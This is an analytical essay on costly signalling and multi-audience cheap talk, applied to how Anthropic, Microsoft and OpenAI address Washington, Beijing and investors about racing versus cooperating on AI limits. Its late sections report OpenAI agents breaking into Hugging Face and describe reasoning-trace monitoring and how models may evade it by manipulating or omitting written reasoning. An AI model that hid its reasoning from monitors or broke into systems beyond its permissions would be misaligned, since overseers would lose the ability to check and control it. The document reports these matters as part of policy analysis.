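Finally, observers may not know the aim behind an act. Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Anthropic's request for tighter chip controls is consistent with its stated wish to gain time for safety, a wish to hold China back permanently, and the commercial interest the Global Times alleged.

### A worked example

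Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much difference the central condition makes. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company would accept verified limits, meaning limits on its AI that outsiders can check. For any act the company performs, the official's new belief is:

(0.30 × chance that a willing company would do it) ÷ (0.30 × chance that a willing company would do it + 0.70 × chance that an unwilling company would do it)

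Suppose an official in a rival government is assessing 1,000 AI companies, of which 300 are willing to accept limits and 700 are not. He expects 90% of the willing companies to publish a message calling for cooperation, and 80% of the unwilling ones to do the same because it pleases regulators and employees. The message would then come from 270 willing companies and 560 unwilling ones. If he knows nothing else about a company that publishes it, the chance that the company is willing is 270 out of 830, or about 33%, which is barely higher than the 30% he would have estimated without the message.

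Now suppose the company gives up something valuable, for example by giving inspectors whom China trusts continuing access to its data centres. The official expects 60% of willing companies and 10% of unwilling ones to do this, which makes 180 willing companies and 70 unwilling ones. His belief that the company is willing therefore rises to 180 out of 250, or 72%. If unwilling companies were just as likely to admit the inspectors, his belief would stay at 30% however much the company gave up.

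The race message instead lowers the chance that a company is willing. If 50% of willing companies and 95% of unwilling ones would send it, 135 willing companies and 532 unwilling ones would send both messages. A company that sends both then has about a 20% chance of being willing, down from 30% before it said anything. The table gives the results for these and some other combinations, all starting from 30%.

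| What the official observes | Willing companies that fit | Unwilling companies that fit | Official's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation message | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Race message | 50% | 95% | 18% |
| Both messages | 45% | 76% | 20% |
| Costly act | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| No costly act | 40% | 90% | 16% |
| Both messages and the costly act | 27% | 8% | 60% |

All the percentages are invented, and the combined rows assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among companies of the same type, those that send one message are no more or less likely to send the other. This assumption is probably false for real companies, since the same policy staff may write both messages. If willing companies usually avoided talk of a race when asking for cooperation, so that only 30% of them sent both messages, the official's belief would fall to about 14%.

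The confidence the official needs depends on the stakes. In Kydd's models, even a peaceful state refuses to cooperate if its trust is below a minimum level. If a successful agreement would benefit China as much as a betrayed one would harm it, the official should favour an agreement once his confidence passes 50%. If betrayal would do three times as much harm as success would do good, he needs 75%, and even the costly act does not raise his confidence that far. Patell and Guest make the more hopeful point that a government can be reassured enough not to attack without being completely convinced.

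### A company that wants the lead first

The official has so far considered only companies that would accept limits and companies that would not. Anthropic prefers to negotiate from a lead, so it fits neither description well. A company that wants a lead first and an agreement later would sincerely call for cooperation while urging the United States to win the race.

Suppose the official decides that 200 of the 700 unwilling companies are lead-first and the other 500 only want to win. He expects 90% of the lead-first companies to send both messages and keeps his other estimates. Of the companies that send both, he would then expect about 19% (135) to be willing to accept limits now, 26% (180) to want the lead first, and 55% (380) to only want to win.

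The two messages raise the probability of the lead-first explanation from 20% to 26%. They also leave a 45% chance that the company would accept verified limits now or later. An official who had never thought of the lead-first type would correctly calculate a 20% chance of acceptance from the same messages. Whether the combination looks like evidence of bad faith therefore depends on which types the observer considers.

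This helps Anthropic only modestly. Companies that just want to win would also call for cooperation while urging the United States to win most of the time, and "a lead first, then an agreement" gives them an excellent cover story. A company that sincerely wants a lead first and then an agreement cannot easily prove it by slowing down now, because it might lose its lead. It would do better to say publicly how large a lead is enough, or to lobby for a law that would end the chip controls once inspections worked, because a company that only wanted to win would be reluctant to do either.

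Even a completely sincere statement might not convince Beijing. Patell and Guest point out that leaders change, and that the same leaders may want different things once they have more power. A company that sincerely intends in 2026 to negotiate once it is ahead may have different managers or different intentions by then.

### Applying the theory to AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. They wrote the report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Helen Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

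| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | The sender can offset the cost over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

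CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if it backs down. This fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. CSET's examples also need to be checked for whether a sender with no interest in cooperation would have done the same. A company might build testing facilities because customers want reliable products, whatever it thinks about cooperation with China.

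One of the report's three case studies compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. According to the report, the card did not work well as a broad signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it and appeared to push competitors into cutting corners. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The report classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and concludes that the delay made its safety commitments more credible.

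Anthropic's delay is better evidence than a press release, since a company that cared only about sales would have been less likely to wait. But it supports only the conclusion that Anthropic was willing in 2023 to give up some revenue to avoid hurrying its competitors. It doesn't indicate whether the company would accept limits that also constrained the United States relative to China.

CSET also discusses multivalent signalling, in which a sender gives more than one signal. The signals can reinforce or contradict each other, and a company's commitments become more credible when its government sends a compatible message. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a second listener can make cheap talk more or less believable.

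### Hidden costs and disputed motives

The theory works best when the observer can see what the sender gave up. Outsiders can see that a company released a model in March, but not the sales it lost by not releasing it in January. Companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep that information private. CSET acknowledges this tension and adds that companies and governments may think about costs differently.

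In the worked example, when a company makes no sacrifice, the official's belief that it is willing to cooperate drops from 30% to 16%, even if it is willing. This assumes he would have noticed a sacrifice. If he notices only half of them, seeing none should lower his belief only to 24%. He should therefore be slower to condemn companies that seem to have done nothing, but companies that have made sacrifices will often get no credit for them.

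Observers may also agree that a company gave something up but disagree about why. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave selected partners access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. An industry source in Washington Examiner's *Security expert* dismissed the company's warnings as hype. Sceptics can point to OpenAI, which in February 2019 called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full and then released it in stages that same year, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

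If the official accepts the hype explanation, he will expect many unwilling companies to hold back a model too. If he raises his estimate of that share from 10% to 40%, seeing a company hold back a model raises his belief that it is willing from 30% to only 39%. Pure hype is hard to reconcile with the results, since Anthropic and about 50 partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. But a company can welcome the publicity even when the danger is real. A Chinese official has another reason to discount the decision, because the restrictions that protected the public also kept the model from China.

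A company's sacrifice may also fail to reassure Beijing because Chinese observers may not treat the company as separate from the American state. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked the laboratory's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind belonged to a private company. Officials who think this way could be certain that Anthropic meant to respect a limit and still worry about what the Pentagon would do with its models.

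## Speaking to Washington, Beijing, investors and regulators at once

An American AI company that wants to reassure Beijing also needs contracts from Washington, money from investors and workable rules from regulators. It faces the multiple-audience problem because each audience hopes to hear something different and can usually read what the company tells the others.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a very simple model of speaking to two audiences at once. A sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Two listeners do not, and each has to choose between two actions, one suited to each state. The sender's claims are cheap talk, and neither listener can check them.

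### Honesty in private and in public

Suppose the sender is an AI company that is either willing to accept verified limits on its AI or racing and would refuse them. Beijing wants to negotiate with a willing company and compete with a racing one. Washington, which is hawkish in this example, wants to give contracts to a racing company and withhold them from a willing one.

For each listener and each state, the model needs one number: how much the company gains if the listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. If the number is negative, the company would rather fool the listener. Write b₁ and b₂ for the gains with Beijing, and w₁ and w₂ for the gains with Washington, where 1 stands for a willing company and 2 for a racing one. A message is believable under these conditions:

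- in private to Beijing, if b₁ ≥ 0 and b₂ ≥ 0
- in private to Washington, if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0
- in public, if b₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and b₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

The public condition uses sums because the company makes one claim to both listeners, so it cannot lie to only one of them.

Suppose a willing company gains 3 if Beijing learns the truth and loses 1 if Washington does. A racing company loses 2 if Beijing learns the truth, because it would prefer Beijing to relax, and gains 4 if Washington does. In private, both kinds of company would tell Beijing that they were willing and Washington that they were racing, so neither government would learn anything. In public, where both governments hear the same statement, honesty gains a willing company 3 − 1 = 2 and a racing company −2 + 4 = 2. Neither has a reason to lie, so both governments can believe what it says.

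A speaker who would lie to two audiences separately may tell the truth when both are listening, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. In one of their examples, a firm wants a high rating from bond raters and low wage demands from a union. In private, it would tell the raters that business was good and the union that business was bad. In public, either claim would help it with one audience and hurt it with the other.

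A second listener can also make a company less honest. In another version of the example, a willing company gains 2 and a racing company gains 1 if Beijing knows the truth, perhaps because the racing company avoids talks that it would later have to abandon. If Washington knows the truth, the willing company loses 4 and the racing company gains 1. Both kinds of company would be honest with Beijing in private. In public, a willing company would lose more in Washington than it gained in Beijing, so it would pretend to be racing. Beijing could then learn nothing from a public statement, although neither kind of company wanted to deceive it. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that treaty negotiators who had to say everything in public might produce only "vacuous posturing".

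The table gives an invented example of each of the five cases in their paper.

| Case | Gains with Beijing | Gains with Washington | Sums | Believable messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | All |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | Public, and private to Beijing |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −2 | −1, 4 | 2, 2 | Public only |
| Subversion | 2, 1 | −4, 1 | −2, 2 | Private to Beijing only |
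| No communication | 1, −3 | −2, 1 | −1, −2 | None |

If a company would be honest with each government in private, it would also be honest with both in public, because if honesty leaves it no worse off with either government, it is no worse off overall. This result holds only when there are two kinds of company. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third kind and found cases in which private talk was informative but public talk was not. AI companies may well come in three kinds, if some want a lead first and an agreement later.

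A promise to accept limits probably resembles the mutual-discipline example, because a racing company would like Beijing to slow down. Beijing should therefore give little weight to such a promise if it is made only in private. Subversion is more likely with technical questions, such as whether a particular safety test works. Even a racing company has some reason to want Chinese developers to know the answer, and some reason to fear how Congress would react if it told them publicly. Companies' private talks with Chinese experts are therefore better suited to such questions than to promises to accept limits.

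### When it pays to be vague

In the model, the sender publicly claims to be either "willing" or "racing". Anthropic and OpenAI make both claims, which in the extreme case would tell a listener nothing. Farrell and Gibbons show that a sender can prefer to reveal nothing. In their example, a boss can promote only one of two candidates, and each will leave if they learn that the other will be promoted. If the boss says nothing, both may stay.

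In the mutual-discipline example, both willing and racing companies do better by staying vague if Beijing still keeps talking and Washington still keeps awarding contracts. A willing company gets 3 from Beijing and avoids its loss of 1 in Washington, so it ends up with 3 instead of the 2 it would get from speaking plainly. A racing company avoids its loss in Beijing and ends up with 4 instead of 2.

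Vagueness helps a company only while Beijing gives it the benefit of the doubt, which depends on what the company is asking for. China would lose little by attending an expert meeting if the company turned out to be racing, so officials might attend even if they saw only a 30% chance that it was willing to cooperate. China would lose much more by limiting its training runs, and at 30% officials would probably refuse. A willing company that stayed vague would then get 0 instead of 2. It should therefore speak plainly, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that a company that stayed vague was racing.

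That suspicion would be unfair if Washington punished willing companies more heavily. If the penalty were 4 instead of 1, a willing company would lose 1 by speaking plainly (3 − 4), so it would have good reason to keep quiet. The US government can impose large penalties. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models. But that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not limits shared with China.

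### Which document reaches whom

Companies write different documents for different audiences, and American law treats false statements in them differently.

| Audience | What it wants to learn | Document | Main penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Whether the company helps the United States stay ahead, and what voters will gain or lose | Testimony | Prosecution for knowing lies |
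| Federal agencies | How a proposed rule would work and what it would cost | Regulatory comments | Prosecution for knowing lies |
| Investors | Revenue, costs and threats to the business | Securities filings | Lawsuits over material errors and omissions |
| Foreign governments, including China's | Whether American companies would accept limits, and whether Washington would support them | Summit speeches | Loss of reputation |
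| Customers, employees and the public | Whether the products are safe and the company keeps its word | Blog posts | Consumer-protection cases over claims about products |

These penalties apply mostly to statements of fact. A chief executive who tells Congress that America must win and tells the United Nations that countries must cooperate breaks no law, because both are opinions about what should happen. A witness can also leave out almost anything nobody asks about. The rules for securities filings are stricter, since investors can sue over an important omission.

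Farrell and Gibbons made a similar distinction. They discussed firms that choose an accounting method knowing that both the stock market and the tax authorities will see the profits they report. They did not count this choice as cheap talk, because the reported profit directly changes the firm's tax bill, whatever anyone believes about it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its Form S-1 on 26 October 2026, which American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they first sell shares to the public. In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) examined the filing's references to China.

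Anthropic warns investors that stricter AI regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made much the same argument, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants more regulation. The warning and Amodei's position differ in purpose more than they contradict each other, because lawyers list every plausible threat to the business in the risk section of a filing, including regulation that the chief executive is lobbying for.

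Amodei wants Washington to tighten export controls, and Anthropic tells investors that these controls have already affected how the world's chip supply is allocated and that further changes could affect the price of computing power. Anthropic also discloses that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to them until the department lifted the restrictions.

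In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That is consistent with Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz also took recursive self-improvement to be the core of Anthropic's business plan, and found that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This would be important new information for a Chinese official who knew only Amodei's appeal for a slower pace.

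Readers disagreed about how frankly Anthropic's filing described the danger. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public, since they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal company. Both may be right, because Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with Anthropic's other writing.

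A warning in a risk section is weak evidence of sincerity because it also protects the company, by making it harder for investors who later lose money to argue that nobody told them. Figures and contracts are better evidence. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

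In Jervis's terms, the commitments are an index, like chip orders. They show that Anthropic expects enormous demand, but not that it will train new models as fast as it can, because the same chips also serve customers who use existing models. Still, both investors and the Chinese government can work out that the company would be left with very large bills if a slowdown hurt sales.

The filing also contains evidence that Anthropic could keep a promise to slow down after investors complain, which would make the promise more credible. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and an entity owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1%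 of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore could not vote the founders out for pausing a model, though they could sell their shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the power to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target, which nobody outside the company can know yet.

### Why separate messages reach everyone

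On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted the first draft of its S-1 to the SEC. Later that week it published an essay in favour of giving the world an option to slow or pause frontier AI. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported the essay together with the company's new valuation of $965 billion.

Chinese readers also saw Anthropic's IPO and its call for a global pause in frontier AI development reported together. In *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 described Anthropic as pursuing two very different strategies at once. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had just told a technology conference that public markets suited a business that needs so much capital. The article added that some observers saw the company's safety warnings as marketing.

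Two days after Anthropic filed its public S-1, Zhou described the tone of its China passages as "distinctly adversarial". Anthropic had written those passages for investors and the SEC, but because the filing was public, anyone in Beijing could read them too.

Nearly everything a company publishes is therefore a public message in Farrell and Gibbons's sense, whatever its intended audience. The company can still choose what to emphasise for each audience, but it cannot safely tell two audiences opposite things, because journalists, rivals and foreign ministries will compare the documents.

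Conversations can still be private, but Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer when someone says in private what he could have said in public. A Chinese official who hears over dinner that an American company would accept limits has to work out why the company hasn't said so publicly. It may be afraid of Washington, or it may be telling Washington the opposite.

### Microsoft from 2023 to 2026

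Microsoft sells to governments and businesses in dozens of countries and has written for most of these audiences. In May 2023 it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, addressed mainly to governments drafting AI laws. The paper proposed licences for the most capable models and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. In 2024 Microsoft published a collection of essays on what AI governance could learn from institutions such as CERN, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. China is a member of the IAEA and the aviation organization, so a body modelled on either would presumably include it.

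In January 2025, by contrast, Microsoft emphasized competition over cooperation. *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, appeared on the first day of a new Congress and two weeks before Trump took office, as GeekWire pointed out. Smith wrote that the United States could not afford to slow its companies with "heavy-handed regulations". He argued that the best response to Chinese competition was to "win the race ahead" by spreading American AI abroad before China could spread its own. He praised international cooperation on regulation, but only among democracies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Pacific.

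Smith made the same case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing where Altman also testified. *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025) reused whole passages of the January post, including a warning about Huawei, which had used Chinese subsidies to sell telecommunications equipment across the developing world and left many countries dependent on it. Smith feared that China would do the same with AI, and expected "the fastest first mover" to win the contest for other countries. He asked for faster permits, more research funding and more AI skills training, but not for government testing of AI models.

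Smith also objected to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued that January, which capped the number of advanced chips that companies could ship to a second tier of countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. He said customers there now feared losing access to American AI and might turn to Chinese suppliers. He wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards that stop chips from being diverted to China.

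Microsoft, like Nvidia, used the race message to argue against an export control. Smith's argument is plausible, since a country that cannot get enough American chips has a reason to look elsewhere. It also suits Microsoft's business, because the company was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries and one of its partners, G42, is based in the UAE. In July, Smith repeated the case for exports at CSIS, a Washington think tank whose board he sits on, with particular attention to the Global South (transcript in *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*, 2025).

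Neither the January post nor the Senate testimony mentions Microsoft's presence in China. The company opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and has sold software there for decades. Smith told a House committee in June 2024 that China brought in about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue. With so little revenue at stake, the company could talk about beating China without much fear for its sales. The laboratory was more awkward to mention, because Smith cited Microsoft Research in both documents as an example of American strength in basic science, and part of it was in Beijing.

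By September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had responded to Amodei's essay by backing deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He also supported embedded evaluators, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026). He wanted more people to have access to AI and more than a few companies to have a say in governing it.

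Three months later, Microsoft went further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy framework published in December. It complained that companies and countries were running a race "without rules". It called for governments to test the most advanced models before release, and for laws requiring that testing. It also proposed international cooperation on testing, serious misuse and cross-border incidents.

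The wording varies even within this framework. One heading promises legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities, but the executive summary proposes only a "conversation" about whether to put such capabilities off-limits. Safety campaigners and nervous customers could each quote the version that suits them.

### One policy or several

On a charitable reading, Microsoft has had one policy throughout and has described different parts of it to different audiences. The race Smith discussed in 2025 was largely about diffusion, or how widely people use AI, while pacing concerns how quickly the most capable models improve. A company can consistently want to spread existing AI as fast as possible while developing more capable models carefully. Nadella made half of this argument in December, when he wrote that AI was already capable enough for much office work (Constantin,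 2026, *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). Microsoft also presents its 2026 framework as building on the 2023 blueprint.

Slower progress at the frontier would suit Microsoft commercially. If existing models are good enough for most of its customers, a slowdown would hurt it less than it would hurt a company whose business depends on having the best model. Microsoft's support for pacing is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice profit than the same position would be from Anthropic or OpenAI. A slowdown could still reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

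The less charitable reading is that Microsoft adopts whatever policy its listeners favour. It proposed licences when Western governments were keen to regulate AI. It warned against heavy-handed regulation in a January 2025 post, when a president who opposed such rules was about to take office. It asked for compulsory testing after other AI companies had already called for restraint. The January post is the hardest to fit into a single policy, because many in the incoming administration would have called a licence for the most capable models heavy-handed.

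The dates make it difficult to tell whether Microsoft adapted its message to its audience or changed its mind, because its audience and circumstances changed together. In the December framework, Microsoft cites loss-of-control incidents from the previous six months, which could lead a sincere company to change its mind. The fairest comparison would use two documents that Microsoft wrote for different audiences in the same month, but no pair of public documents closely matches that description.

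On balance, selective description is the better explanation. Smith never told Congress that testing was a bad idea, and he supported security conditions on chip exports while attacking the caps. But he left out a great deal. A senator who relied on his testimony would not have known that Microsoft had proposed licensing frontier models two years earlier, and a Chinese official would have seen no sign in it that the company wanted China in any agreement.

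Microsoft's instructions to its Washington lobbyists in early 2025, which it is unlikely to publish, would show whether it had more than one policy. If it told them to lead with exports but support compulsory testing whenever a lawmaker raised it, Microsoft had one policy and chose what to stress. If it told them to resist testing while its staff elsewhere were promoting it, the company had at least two.

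The best public substitute would be Microsoft's line-by-line comments on a bill that made testing compulsory. General support for testing pleases almost everyone, but a bill has to specify which models it covers, who can block a release and what happens to a company that refuses. For Beijing, the most useful detail would be a list of the countries Microsoft wants in its international testing scheme. If the list included China, Microsoft would have to defend that choice before Congress.

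## How OpenAI's position changed between 2023 and 2026

As with Microsoft, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI changed its mind or adapted to its audience. It asked for an international inspectorate in 2023, for help winning a race against China in 2024 and 2025, and for shared standards on when to slow down in 2026. Altman made all three requests, so a change of chief executive cannot explain why they differed.

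OpenAI's latest statement can be taken as its position if the company changed its mind because of new evidence, but if it was responding to a new audience, its position may change again when the audience does. To tell which happened, it helps to know which proposals OpenAI withdrew, which it merely stopped mentioning, and what else was happening at the time.

### From an inspectorate to a race

Altman wrote the May 2023 proposal for an IAEA-like authority with his fellow OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They named no rival country. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily doing some of what the agency might later require, and that individual countries could then adopt the same rules. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say, which would have made it easier for a government that censors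 speech to join. The three did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence, which they thought would take something like worldwide surveillance and might fail even then.

The next month, Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. He said China should play a key role in shaping safety rules for AI, and that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines*.

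On 25 July 2024, sixteen days after OpenAI blocked API traffic from China, Altman published an article in the Washington Post. He described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He wanted a coalition led by the United States, and told Axios that the democratic world needed "to win here".

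Altman listed four things that the United States had to get right:

1. Security, to stop hackers stealing training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.
2. Infrastructure, including many more data centres and power plants.
3. "Commercial diplomacy", including clear rules on export controls and foreign investment.
4. Global governance, for which he offered two possible models, the IAEA and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet addresses.

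Altman kept his 2023 proposal for an IAEA for AI, but he moved it to the end of a list and added a very different alternative, an ICANN for AI. An IAEA for AI would let a body that includes rival states inspect American companies. The US government set up ICANN in 1998, so an ICANN for AI could start under American authority and admit other countries later. The IAEA proposal also fits badly with the rest of the article, because an agency that included both democracies and authoritarian states would be a third option beyond the two the article presents.

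OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. In it, OpenAI called AI "a race America can and must win". It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and warned that whatever the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. OpenAI still wanted an international coalition to work on shared safety standards, but one led by the United States. It offered the coalition as an alternative to a patchwork of state and international regulations that might make American companies less competitive.

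Altman's requests to Congress changed even more. In May 2023 he asked senators for a new federal agency to license and audit AI models. Two years later he asked them for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). He mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 but hardly at all in 2025. The 2025 hearing was about beating China, which explains some of the difference, but he could still have brought up safety.

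OpenAI stated the race message most plainly in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), an infrastructure paper published that September. It noted that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. OpenAI asked for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. It also wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can give chosen projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. The paper proposed an international alliance of "like-minded nations" to build and export AI infrastructure, but it did not propose international oversight.

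### The return of slowing down

OpenAI called for cooperation again only two months later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). The company raised the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to improving itself. It asked leading developers to share safety research and find ways to reduce "race dynamics". It also said superintelligence would probably require agencies in several countries to coordinate.

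In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said the world might need "something like the IAEA", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" there should eventually be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, and that one of the organisation's goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary.

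OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved, according to Semafor. He told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. He also said OpenAI had helped word the Pacing the Frontier statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

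In August OpenAI paused some of its work on models after finding that its next one, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in the middle of that month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

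Three days later came the company's most detailed argument for slowing down. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explained that OpenAI checks its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the models have no incentive to hide bad intentions there. He gave three reasons why this check is becoming less reliable:

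- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI does have to supervise.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Newer models can do more without writing any reasoning out.

Pachocki thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was that defenders will need them against other people's AI, but he did not accept this as an excuse for recklessness. He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that developers would commonly slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

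Pachocki never mentions China or the United States in the essay, but he does describe competitive pressure. He says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating such research is not necessarily what researchers should collectively do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* cited another OpenAI post from the same day, which reported that the company's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves.

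Altman answered Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The next day he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America could excuse recklessness, that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies needed Washington's help with international coordination (凤凰网, 2026, *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事*). In the same post he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

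One of Altman's reasons was that people needed to stay confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had made a similar argument a few days earlier in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He called for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, and wrote that strong safeguards were necessary for "lasting American leadership" because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. OpenAI was now presenting safety rules as a way to keep America's lead, whereas in 2025 it had presented regulation as a possible threat to that lead.

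Altman has since continued to combine the two messages. In October he said he wanted the United States to lead but rejected the idea that only Americans should benefit, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). On 30 November he called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety measures improve. In the same announcement, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

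| Date | International arrangement | Slowing down | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | IAEA-like inspectorate | Possible yearly limit on capability growth | Not mentioned |
| July 2024 | US-led coalition; IAEA or ICANN as models | Not one of the four priorities | Central |
| January 2025 | US-led coalition on safety standards | Not proposed | Central |
| September 2025 | Alliance to build and export infrastructure | Not proposed | Central |
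| November 2025 | Coordination among several countries' agencies | Raised as a question | Not mentioned |
| June 2026 | Organisation to coordinate leading projects | When necessary | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | Compatible global standards | When safety requires it | A reason for safety rules |

### What Altman meant by "democratic"

In 2023 Altman and his co-authors wanted people around the world, which would include people in China, to decide democratically on the limits of AI. In 2024 Altman instead used "democratic AI" to mean the AI of one group of countries, in opposition to the AI of another.

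By 2026 Altman was often describing a different choice, between concentrated power and power that many people share. In New Delhi he said that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, drew the same contrast. By this standard an American monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous, even though it would count as democratic in the sense he used in 2024.

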